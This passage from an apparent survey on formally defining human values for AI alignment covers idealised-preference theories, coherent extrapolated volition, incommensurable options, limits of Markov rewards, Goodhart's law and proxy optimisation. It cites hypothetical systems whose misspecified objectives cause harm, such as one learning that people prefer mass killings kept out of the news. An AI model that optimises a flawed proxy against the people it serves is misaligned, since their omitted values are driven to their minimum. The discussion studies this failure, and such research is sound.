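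Suppose the viewer wants to watch a documentary about octopuses because she is curious about them. On the simplest version of the theory, watching it is valuable for her if and only if she would want to watch it when fully informed. But a fully informed viewer already knows everything in the film and has no curiosity left to satisfy. The theory then implies that the documentary has no value for the actual viewer, who knows almost nothing about octopuses. The same reasoning would show that information has no value for anyone, because a fully informed person would not want more of it.

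Railton's adviser avoids this problem. Viewer-Plus doesn't need the documentary, but she can see that the actual viewer would enjoy it and learn from it, so she wants the actual viewer to watch it. Coherent extrapolated volition is similar, since it depends on what extrapolated people would want the AI to do for people as they are.

The repair makes the adviser's attitude to the actual person very important. David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that someone with vastly greater powers might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and might even prefer that self to die. Few people would accept that as an account of what is good for them. A defender can require that the adviser care about the actual person, but this is circular, because caring about someone is at least partly wanting what is good for her, which the theory was supposed to define. The defender might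 instead require the adviser to want whatever best satisfies the person's present desires. That condition is not circular, and it gives the right answer about Lonnie's milk if he most wants to feel better. But it does not help Harriet, because her present desires are the problem.

### Comparing possible lives

Sobel also doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. The viewer would have to know what it is like from the inside to be a nun, a surgeon or a mother of five to judge which life would be best for her, and she can't learn that from a description. If she lived the lives one after another, she would bring memories of the first into the second, and a nun who remembers being a surgeon is not living an ordinary nun's life. If somebody erased her memories between lives and restored them all at the end, she would have to compare the lives as a person with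 several lifetimes of experience, who might now find dull what would thrill a beginner.

Connie Rosati made a related point in 1995. What a person notices and enjoys depends on her character, so a shy person and a bold one can experience the same party quite differently. To appreciate every life the person might lead, the adviser would have to take on incompatible characters. Even if she managed this, she would be so unlike the original person that it is unclear why her wishes should count as that person's own advice.

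Carlsmith illustrates this with an imagined version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light between tiny mirrors. It can't explain to the actual Carlsmith why these machines are good, but it warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or just become alien to him.

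The best reply is to require less of the adviser. Someone who has lived in both a city and a village knows something useful about each, even if she can't fully recover how either felt at the time. For most decisions an adviser only needs to compare a few similar options, and she can do that while she is still recognisably the same person. Yudkowsky's measure of distance serves a similar purpose. But a theory restricted in this way can't settle choices between very different lives, and somebody has to decide how much the adviser may differ from the actual person.

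### Why idealise at all?

In his 2005 article "Why Idealize?", David Enoch argues that people who define value by ideal responses, such as a person's informed wants, cannot justify relying on information in the way we justify relying on a clock. We trust someone who can see an accurate clock over someone guessing in the dark because there is a fact about the time, and looking at a clock is a good way to find it out. But on their view, a person's informed wants *make* things valuable for her, so they cannot recommend information as a way to discover value that is already there.

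If they say that uninformed wants give the wrong results, as with Lonnie's milk, they are relying on an independent view of which results are right. Enoch also argued that idealising fits badly with why many people tied value to desire. They wanted to keep value close to what actually moves us, and an adviser's wants may not move us at all.

Sobel replied in 2009 that information matters because people want things as they believe them to be. Alfred's affection is for a puppy that can feel, so the robot was never what he wanted. If he learns the truth, he can respond to the robot as it is. This reply is convincing for mistakes of fact, but it doesn't explain why Denny's vivid imagination should count for more than his present indifference, or calm for more than anger. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both missed the different roles idealisation can play. In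 his view, subjectivism's central idea calls for some idealisation, but not the kind most subjectivists have in mind.

Carlsmith considers another answer, that once a person has all the facts, she has nothing more to learn from the world and the rest is up to her. He has some sympathy with this answer, but he asks whether it should apply to a man who cares little for the truth and would gladly deceive himself, since this man's ideal self would have to learn things that he would rather not know.

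Enoch's challenge is easier to meet if the target is what a person already values. If her values are a present fact about her mind, being informed and calm may simply be good conditions for discovering them. Carlsmith imagines a robot with the instruction to make paperclips written into its code. Anyone could learn its goal by reading the code, without imagining a better-informed robot. Similarly, if a person already has settled values, her informed preferences are evidence of those values, and something else has to define them.

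### Where different procedures end

Carlsmith thinks that most people have no settled goal of this kind. They have a tangle of wants, habits and principles, which the procedure is supposed to turn into something definite. The choice of procedure therefore determines the result.

He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods and no errors of logic. Suppose that an altruist learns that it would do the same to her:

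| | Her values afterwards | What she then thinks of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| She reflects after reading the novel | Egoist | The book opened her eyes |
| She reflects without reading it | Altruist | She was right to avoid being brainwashed |

Each procedure leaves her glad that she followed it. Requiring full information would favour reading the novel, but the order in which she learns things could still matter. Even if she eventually has every experience on the list, she may end up wanting different things if she reads the novel before making close friends than if she reads it afterwards.

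A person with full information also has decisions left to make. She may have to give up either a principle or a strong intuition that conflicts with it, and she can't work out which by learning more facts.

Carlsmith asks whether a person's own attitudes could select the idealisation procedure. If she uses her present attitudes, she may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value. This would also make her present views about procedure infallible, although people revise such views when they see where they lead. If she uses the attitudes she would have after idealisation, she must already know which idealisation to use. She could accept any procedure that she would endorse after going through it, but this test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably endorse the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips.

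Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, she can ask why it isn't a hundred copies and a billion years. Stuart Armstrong has raised a similar worry about methods for working out people's values.

The problem is sharper when a procedure has to combine many people. One proposal for coherent extrapolated volition has people's extrapolated selves bargain, and if talks fail, one of them chosen at random becomes dictator. In a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in this. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, an ordinary person can expect

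0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

if talks fail. She would therefore be better off accepting a future that contains nothing at all for her, which is worth 0. The 1% can demand everything in return for not creating hell. With a different fallback they would lose this power, although nobody's values would have changed.

Carlsmith suggests two replies. One is that reasonable procedures may converge if people reflect for long enough. Nobody has carried out such a procedure, though, and the novel shows how convergence could fail. The other is to tolerate some vagueness, as we do with words like "bald". Hardly any plausible ideal version of a person would want to spend her life eating bricks, so we can be confident that this is not valuable for her, even if those versions disagree about much else.

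This is a good reply, but it leaves a definition with gaps, like Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, which compares two options only when a person never chooses inconsistently between them. The more procedures we count as reasonable, the fewer conclusions they will all share. To keep the gaps small, somebody has to exclude some procedures, and the altruist and the egoist will exclude different ones.

Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give their hypothetical selves. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self. If Carlsmith is right, some of what a person values is not yet settled, and no definition could specify it in advance from facts about what she would want.

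### An instruction, not an analysis

Yudkowsky defends extrapolation differently, arguing that it doesn't have to be a correct analysis of "good". He describes it as a first step whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Extrapolated people might choose to replace it with something else. The programmers only have to write a starting point good enough to improve on.

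On this view, extrapolation is a careful way of helping someone. In an example on Arbital, a friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew there was no orange juice. You don't need a theory of what is good for her to do this, and it would be silly to bring her nothing because you lack one.

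People who disagree about values may also find such an instruction easier to accept than a list of values. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a preferred figure into a machine, but both might accept a machine that worked out the mass from evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, while reflection may lead two people to different values. Arbital says the AI should leave alone the matters on which people would still disagree. For example, if they would agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but would disagree about pizza toppings, it should protect them from becoming paperclips and let them choose their own pizza.

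This defence answers much of what Enoch and Carlsmith say. An instruction can be the best one available even if it tracks no independent truth and several others are about as good. But someone has to judge that it is the best, and its defenders do so partly by its results. If an extrapolation found no agreement even on whether people should be turned into paperclips, Arbital's advice would be to suspect that somebody had extrapolated people's wishes in a silly way. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the outcome before the AI acts. He also accepts that different starting points might lead to different final rules, and says he would not mind as long as people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". Checking the results is sensible if extrapolation is a proxy for what people value, but if it *defined* what they value, nobody would have any basis for rejecting its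 result.

Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition sometimes go beyond the modest claim. Arbital describes it as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence that people know how to align, and Arbital's page on the moral theory identifies what is right for a person with the result of extrapolating her mind. The objections to a definition still apply to those claims.

### Stating the conditions without value words

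A formal definition can't rely on value words, so the wording of C matters. Many versions use phrases such as "relevant information", "reasonable reflection" and "undistorted judgement". Some normative words are harmless. "She makes no errors of logic" uses a standard of correctness, but logicians can state it without knowing what she values. "Relevant" is harder to define, because the facts relevant to a choice seem to be those that bear on what matters to her. Arbital concedes that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden, and suggests that developers might have to teach a machine what these phrases mean instead of specifying it formally.

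Neutral replacements exist, but each one admits awkward cases, some of which come from Carlsmith:

| Condition | A neutral version | An awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| She is fully informed | She believes every true statement | She has read the novel that makes people egoists |
| She is calm | Her pulse and stress hormones are low | She is too calm to care about a stranger's pain |
| Nobody has manipulated her | Nobody has drugged, hypnotised or threatened her | A pattern of flashing pixels has changed her values |
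| She is who she wants to be | She has the traits that she now says she wants | She wants never to question her leader |

Under a cleverer test, an influence is manipulative if it would have worked whatever its message. Flashing pixels that could convince someone of anything would correctly count as manipulative. But most people would have grown to love whichever town they were brought up in, so the upbringing that gave them their love of home would count too, and few would call that brainwashing. The egoist novel might not count, because it persuades people through its content.

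Christiano's formula shows that a definition can avoid value words completely. It still makes sense to ask Moore's open question, "H would give this world a high number, but is it what she values?" That doesn't by itself refute the definition, just as water can be H2O even though it makes sense to ask whether it is. Arbital's answer to Moore is much the same as Jackson's, that a correct definition need not be obvious. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky compares a person's morality to a six-state program that prints more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops. Someone can read the whole program and still be wrong about what it will do.

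This explains how a correct definition could seem doubtful, but not how to tell that a definition is correct. If H goes mad after ten simulated years and outputs a number at random, almost everyone will say that the formula has failed. Its author can add a rule that H must stay sane, but then needs a neutral test for sanity that doesn't exclude unusual but sincere convictions. He could also ask the actual person which changes to H she would accept. Yudkowsky suggests something like this when he says that people's wishes should be extrapolated in the way they want. That avoids value words, but it relies on her present views about reflection, so if she never wants to question her leader, H will never do so either.

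## Whether one numerical scale can hold what people value

Even if we knew whether choices, ratings or informed wishes determine what a person values, we would still need a way to represent those values. Most formal definitions assign one number to each outcome, which requires further assumptions that people's values may not satisfy.

The most disputed assumption is *completeness*, which means that of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Anyone who scores options with single numbers assumes completeness. Completeness allows ties, so someone can like apples and bananas equally. It rules out someone for whom neither option is better and the two aren't equally good, like the person who couldn't rank the pyramids and the panda.

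### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes. A woman could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better for her than the other. Now suppose the law firm offers her $5,000 a year more. That beats the original legal career, but it still doesn't seem better than music. The argument then runs:

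1. Law is neither better nor worse for her than music.
2. Law with the extra $5,000 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra $5,000 is not better than music.
4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music.
5. So law and music are not equally good, and completeness is false.

A utility function can't reproduce these judgements. It would need u(law) = u(music) to satisfy step 1, and u(better-paid law) > u(law) to satisfy step 2. Then u(better-paid law) > u(music), which contradicts step 3.

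One reply is that she doesn't know enough. Perhaps one career really is better for her, and $5,000 is too little to settle her doubts about which. This would explain all her judgements without giving up completeness. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, answers with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would help the war effort and how much his mother would suffer. That is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about a degree of knowledge that nobody has.

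Another reply is that "better" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Law might likewise be a borderline case of "better than music". On this view, it isn't false that one of the three relations holds, but which one is indeterminate. The philosopher John Broome argues that such vagueness rules out cases where none of the three relations holds, but his argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

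The vagueness reply may rescue completeness as a claim about value, but it doesn't rescue a single numerical scale. If there is no settled fact about whether law is better than music, giving each a number would misrepresent the comparison as settled. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) accepts the small-improvement argument but holds that such options can still be compared, because they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". A single scale can't represent this relation either, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. Of these replies, only the claim that the person choosing lacks knowledge would leave the single scale intact.

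Defenders of utility theory also argue that gaps are irrational because they can cost a person money. Suppose the woman has the better-paid legal job. She doesn't prefer it to music, so she may swap it for music. She doesn't prefer music to the ordinary legal job either, so she may swap again and end up $5,000 a year worse off. But she can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses this reply, which it credits to Elliott Thornley and others, to argue that rationality doesn't require completeness. Even if it did, a definition of what people value would have to describe the gaps they actually have, and the paper cites experiments that found such gaps.

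### What preference data leave out

A system that learns from choices usually has no way to record a gap in a person's preferences. Wang gives the example of a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. He may prefer Lisbon, he may find the cities impossible to rank and pick one arbitrarily, or he may have started with no preference and formed one by thinking about it. The system records the same choice in all three cases.

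More comparisons help a little. Suppose many people similar to the woman choose the better-paid legal career over the ordinary one 95% of the time, but split evenly between music and either legal career. If a company compares each pair equally often and fits one score per option, as chatbot developers do, the scores are about 0.66 for better-paid law, 0 for music and −0.66 for ordinary law. The model predicts that 66% will choose better-paid law over music, when only 50% do, and it ranks all three careers although these people rank only the two legal ones.

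The raw percentages contain more information than the scores. If people found law and music equally good, they would choose better-paid law over music about as often as they choose better-paid law over ordinary law. A clearly lower percentage would therefore be evidence against equality. Wang claims that behaviour cannot clearly separate gaps from equality or uncertainty, which understates what choices can show about equality. But people who were unsure which career was better could produce the same percentages. Wang considers adding an "incommensurable" button to surveys, but doubts that most respondents could use it consistently.

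Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. A common alternative to a single score is to list the *Pareto-optimal* options, those that no other option beats on every count. This doesn't solve the problem, because the list can include options that are easy to rank. For example, it would include both preventing a genocide and having a slice of cake, because preventing the genocide provides no cake. Wang admits that the argument may not apply directly to language models, because it is unclear whether they weigh real options. They can describe a choice as hard, but developers commonly train them with a single score, which settles the trade-offs.

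Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a more limited conclusion. They think a single reward is reasonable for a system with a narrow job, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They think it is much less suitable for an assistant that helps with a person's whole life. Their example is someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a rich country without political freedom. If an assistant treats one of these as better before she has formed a view, it may steer her towards a preference she never had.

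### Rewards given step by step

Reward functions are more restrictive than utility functions. The standard form, a *Markov* reward, gives each step a number that depends only on the current situation and action (and sometimes the next situation), not on what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed with any such reward.

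In the simplest case, an agent passes through two states, has the same two actions in each, and should take the same action in both. Suppose an assistant edits two chapters of a book in order, and the author doesn't mind whether the spelling is British or American, as long as it matches. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the spelling chosen in each chapter, and let γ be the discount on the later reward.

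| Chapter 1 | Chapter 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| British | British | r₁(British) + γr₂(British) |
| American | American | r₁(American) + γr₂(American) |
| British | American | r₁(British) + γr₂(American) |
| American | British | r₁(American) + γr₂(British) |

The two matching versions together contain the same four terms as the two mixed ones, so the pairs have the same sum. If each matching version earned more than each mixed one, the matching pair would have a larger sum, so no choice of rewards can make both matching versions better than both mixed ones. Abel and colleagues prove this for the task of taking a *different* action in each state, which becomes the matching task if we swap the names of the actions in one state.

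Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets fitted no Markov reward. The fraction that fitted one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient method for either constructing a suitable reward or showing that none exists.

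Another of their theorems matters more for a definition of values, because such a definition should apply wherever a person goes. The theorem shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward is suitable in all of them. A developer who finds one reward that works at home and another that works at the office may therefore still lack a single description of what the person wants.

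Another example is a task that specifies what an agent should do in a situation it never reaches. Markov rewards can't express this, because two agents that differ only in what they would do in that situation earn the same total reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) exclude such tasks in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by assuming that policies with the same results are equally good. This assumption is sensible for most engineering goals but less obviously right for values. Someone may value having a friend who *would* help in an emergency, even if no emergency ever comes.

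### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as making the expected total of a single reward as large as possible. Bowling and colleagues worked out what a person's preferences have to be like for this to be true. They consider preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. A Markov reward fits these preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

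| Axiom | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She prefers one of any two options or is indifferent | The woman who can't rank law and music |
| Transitivity | If she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C | A shopper whose preferences go in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change how she ranks them | A taxi firm with a limit on average accidents |
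| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | A parent who would accept no risk to her child, however small, for an extra $100 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can shrink her preference between two continuations but not reverse it | The author who wants matching spelling |

Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips a day as possible, provided that its cars average no more than 10 scrapes a year. Plan A gives 50 trips and 10 scrapes, plan B gives 70 trips and 15 scrapes, and plan C gives 40 trips and 5 scrapes. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it must choose between two coin tosses, one between A and C and the other between B and C. The first averages 45 trips and 7.5 scrapes, and the second averages 55 trips and 10 scrapes. Both are within the limit, so the firm prefers the second, which includes B. If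 the firm always maximises average utility, no utility function can fit both preferences.

The fifth axiom is new. When the first four hold, it says that if t is an initial step and A and B are possible continuations,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The right-hand side can't change sign when t changes. But after a British first chapter the author prefers a British second chapter, and after an American first chapter an American one. That reverses the preference, so no choice of γ will do.

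The first four axioms are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. If matching chapters are worth 1 and mixed chapters 0, the assistant gets 0 for the first chapter, then 1 if the second matches it. A single number can therefore represent the author's wish, as long as it is assigned to the whole book.

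Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor refute the reward hypothesis outright. They distinguish having a goal from pursuing it well, so people's irrational behaviour doesn't by itself show that their goals break the axioms. But on completeness, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a developer who uses a reward function can encode only goals without gaps of this kind. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds exact conditions for three classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

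### Rewards with a memory

The simplest repair for the editing task is to let the reward depend on history, or to include the relevant history in the description of the current state. "Editing chapter 2 after a British chapter 1" then counts as a different state from "editing chapter 2 after an American chapter 1". The same approach works for promises, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give as an example of what ordinary reward functions can't easily express. The reward for giving a neighbour $50 can then depend on whether the giver had promised it.

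This repair removes the step-by-step limit completely, but it makes the reward harder to learn. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, and no one can rate more than a tiny fraction of them. The repair also brings back the problem of the polite guest's last apple. If any detail of the past may matter, some reward will fit whatever a person does, but that reward need not give any guidance about future choices.

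Developers therefore need a format that records some parts of the past and leaves out others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest temporal logics, which can express conditions such as "after a promise, eventually keep it", and reward machines, which track the agent's stage in a task. Whoever designs the format still has to decide which parts of the past matter to the person.

### Several utility functions at once

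Adding memory doesn't remove the assumption of completeness, because giving a whole life a number still ranks it against every other life. To leave some options unranked, a definition can use a set of utility functions and rank one option above another only if every function in the set agrees. Wang proposes something similar for AI agents, following a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz in which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

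Suppose the woman scores each career from 0 to 10 for pay and for enjoyment, and thinks it reasonable to give pay either 40% or 60% of the weight:

| | Pay | Enjoyment | Total if pay counts 40% | Total if pay counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Better-paid law | 8.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Music | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Both weightings rank better-paid law above law, but they differ on whether either legal career is better than music. These are the judgements in the small-improvement argument. A raise large enough to lift law's pay score to 10 would make law better than music under both weightings, with totals of 6.4 and 7.6, which also seems right. The rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's partial ranking, but its gaps come from what she considers reasonable rather than from conflicts between her choices.

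The rule also answers a puzzle that Caspar Hare devised. Suppose a coin toss decides her career, and she can choose what each side means. Under the first plan, heads means law with a raise and tails means music with a small raise. Under the second, heads means music and tails means law, both at ordinary pay. Hare thinks she should take the first plan, because it gives each career the same chance as the second and adds a raise. Every utility function that assigns more utility to a career with a raise ranks the first plan higher, so a set of such functions supports Hare's answer. But however the coin lands, she can't say that the first plan gave her a better career than the second would have, so someone who compares the plans' results on each side of the coin may not accept his answer.

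Someone also has to decide which weights belong in the set. If she thinks weights between 40% and 60% are reasonable, it is hard to see why 39.9% isn't. Any exact definition, whether or not it uses a single number, has to draw such a line, even if the value it describes has no sharp boundary. A small error at the boundary may do little harm, though.

An agent that knows a choice is hard still has to decide whether to ask the person, pick at random or try to settle the matter itself. Wang and Chang both think people can resolve hard choices by thinking about them until they prefer one option. Chang thinks a person can create a reason to stick with a career by committing herself to it. If so, a definition that left the woman's careers unranked before she committed herself was not missing anything.

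### Describing values in words

A set of utility functions still doesn't represent a person's reasons for preferring one thing to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we need those reasons to predict what she would endorse in unfamiliar situations. They describe decisions in three stages. A person judges her options by separate standards, such as honesty and beauty, then weighs these judgements against each other where she can, and finally decides. Some options may remain unranked after the second stage.

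*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) puts the standards people choose by into words. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion is a value in this sense, because it concerns something she cares about for its own sake.

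Their method uses a chatbot to interview people about how an AI system should answer a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. The chatbot writes a "values card" summarising what each person attends to. One criterion was whether the answer helps the girl make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another was whether it helps her find people with more life experience. Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser in a given situation, and their judgements form a network called a *moral graph*. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest.

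The cards give a developer much more to work with than "autonomy" or a thumbs-up, and they let different values apply in different situations. But the trial measured approval of the process, and people might approve of a card whether it describes them well or merely flatters them. "Wiser" is also a value word, so the graph is not a strict definition unless "wiser" just means "the card participants pick", which would make it another definition by approval.

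Klingefjord and colleagues leave training a model for later work, but say developers could turn the moral graph into an objective function. If that function gives each answer a single score, it reintroduces completeness, meaning that any two answers are either ranked or tied, however detailed the values cards are. Developers could keep several scores instead, but they would need a rule for acting when the scores rank answers differently.

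### What a value attaches to

Even the richest format faces the difficulty that people value things as they understand them in their own picture of the world, as John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, observes in *The Pointers Problem*. A woman who values a friendship values the friendship itself, which she infers from what she sees and hears. She doesn't value a pattern of light reaching her eyes, since an impostor could produce the same pattern, or an arrangement of atoms, since people valued friendship long before they had heard of atoms.

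Wentworth considers an idealised person who chooses actions to maximise the expected value of u(X), where X stands for the things in her model of the world, such as trees, friends and other people's happiness. Most of these are *latent variables*, which she infers rather than observes directly. An AI system may have a more accurate model with different variables. Applying u then requires knowing which of the system's variables, if any, correspond to hers, and u doesn't contain that information.

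Wentworth's clearest case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. No physical state makes this true, because there are no ghosts. If a system applies her utility function u using its own model of the world, u may have no inputs. If it uses her model instead, it inherits her mistakes about how the world works.

A developer could avoid the problem by defining a person's values in terms of what she observes or reports, but that would define something other than her values. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if the pictures include news of mass graves, but if they don't, she doesn't notice the killings. The system may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

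Wentworth thinks some concepts are in better shape than "ghost". "Tree" picks out a pattern that occurs all over the world, and examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. An alien with a very different picture of the world could find the same pattern. The contrast is like that between water, which chemists explained, and phlogiston, which they gave up. Friendship is probably closer to trees, since knowing that two people are friends lets someone predict a good deal about them, but its boundaries are less clear. If a chatbot remembers a woman's birthday, comforts her and never tires of her, her old concept of friendship may not settle whether it is a friend.

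She might settle the question by learning more about chatbots and deciding what she had cared about all along. A definition based on idealised preferences can include this step, but its answer then depends on how it idealises her. The woman who wanted ghosts to be happy might stop caring once she learned that ghosts don't exist, or she might come to care about how living people remember the dead.

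Sets of utility functions and values cards have the same difficulty, because both need a specification of what their terms apply to. So the pointers problem, unlike completeness or the step-by-step limit, affects every formal definition that is about the world and not just about a person's responses to it. The problem is unsolved, but it doesn't prove that no definition can succeed. Where a concept corresponds to a real pattern, as "tree" does, someone may find an exact way to point to it.

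## How nearly right a definition must be

Suppose somebody found an exact way to point to the things a person values, and wrote a definition that was nearly right. That might satisfy an engineer, who only needs a definition close enough for a system to optimise safely. Whether it is close enough depends on where its errors are and how hard the system optimises.

### Small errors everywhere

Some errors are harmless however hard a system optimises. Let G(π) be what a plan π is really worth to the person and S(π) the score that the definition gives it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If plan A has the highest score but plan B is really the best, then

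G(B) ≤ S(B) + ε ≤ S(A) + ε ≤ G(A) + 2ε.

An agent that picks A therefore loses at most 2ε, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. If no score is off by more than 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) contains a similar result for an agent that acts over many steps. If its utility function is off by at most ε at each step and it discounts later steps by γ, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it loses at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

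This guarantee requires a limit on the error for *every* plan, and nobody can check every plan. A developer might check a sample and find only small errors. But an optimiser picks the plan with the highest score rather than a random one, and a plan may score highly because the definition is wrong about it.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Most people know *Goodhart's law* in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

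El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this happens. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it. Then they ask what happens to G when someone keeps only the options with the highest M. The answer depends on how common very large errors are:

| Errors | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
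|---|---|
| Normal distribution, so very large errors hardly ever occur | It keeps improving |
| Exponential distribution, so large errors are more common | It improves, then levels off |
| Power law, so a few errors are enormous | It improves, then falls back to the average of an unselected option |

The second and third rows assume that G has an upper limit. In the third, an option reaches the very top of the ranking mainly because of a huge error unrelated to how good the option is.

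For errors of this last kind, selecting too strictly can backfire even when the measure correlates highly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that at a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options is counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

The result can be worse if the errors depend on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which errors tend to be largest for the worst options, so maximising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

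El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation service. They drew 100,000 rules for choosing what to show a user and scored each one by a measure and by the true goal. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, and differed only because the measure underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape the user's tastes. The rule that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available rule scored 56,539. The simulation is far too simple to represent a real service, but it shows that one wrong number in an otherwise correct definition can lead to choosing a rule that does badly on the true goal.

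### Leaving something out

A definition may also get some of the things a person values right and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. It describes the world as a list of attributes, each of which adds to the person's utility. The machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

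They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy, and use them to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the machine can't have settled.

In their example, a company that runs a feed cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. It puts only the first two in the proxy because the others are hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level, and the same happens whichever two attributes the company includes.

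A second theorem concerns how far utility can fall. Suppose that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Precisely, for every number u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have utility of at least u form a *compact* set, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges.) Then maximising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

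Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this is the wrong condition. Suppose we care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and utility is x + y. Neither can go below 0, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the machine maximises x alone. This reduces y to 0 and raises x to about 4.25, where 2ˣ = 19.

| Starting point | Utility at the start | Utility after maximising x | Best possible utility |
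|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 |

The proxy does harm when it starts from (3, 3) and a little good when it starts from (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The proxy does better from (2, 2) only because beauty has little room to fall there. Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much. The condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet a proxy can do harm in such a world too.

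Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* requires every state with the highest possible utility to have at least one missing feature above its minimum. If it holds, a machine that maximises the proxy never ends in the best state. It holds in the example, where the best state has x and y both at about 3.32. *Actual Balance* requires some missing feature to be above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum to be worse than the present one. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than we are now. It holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

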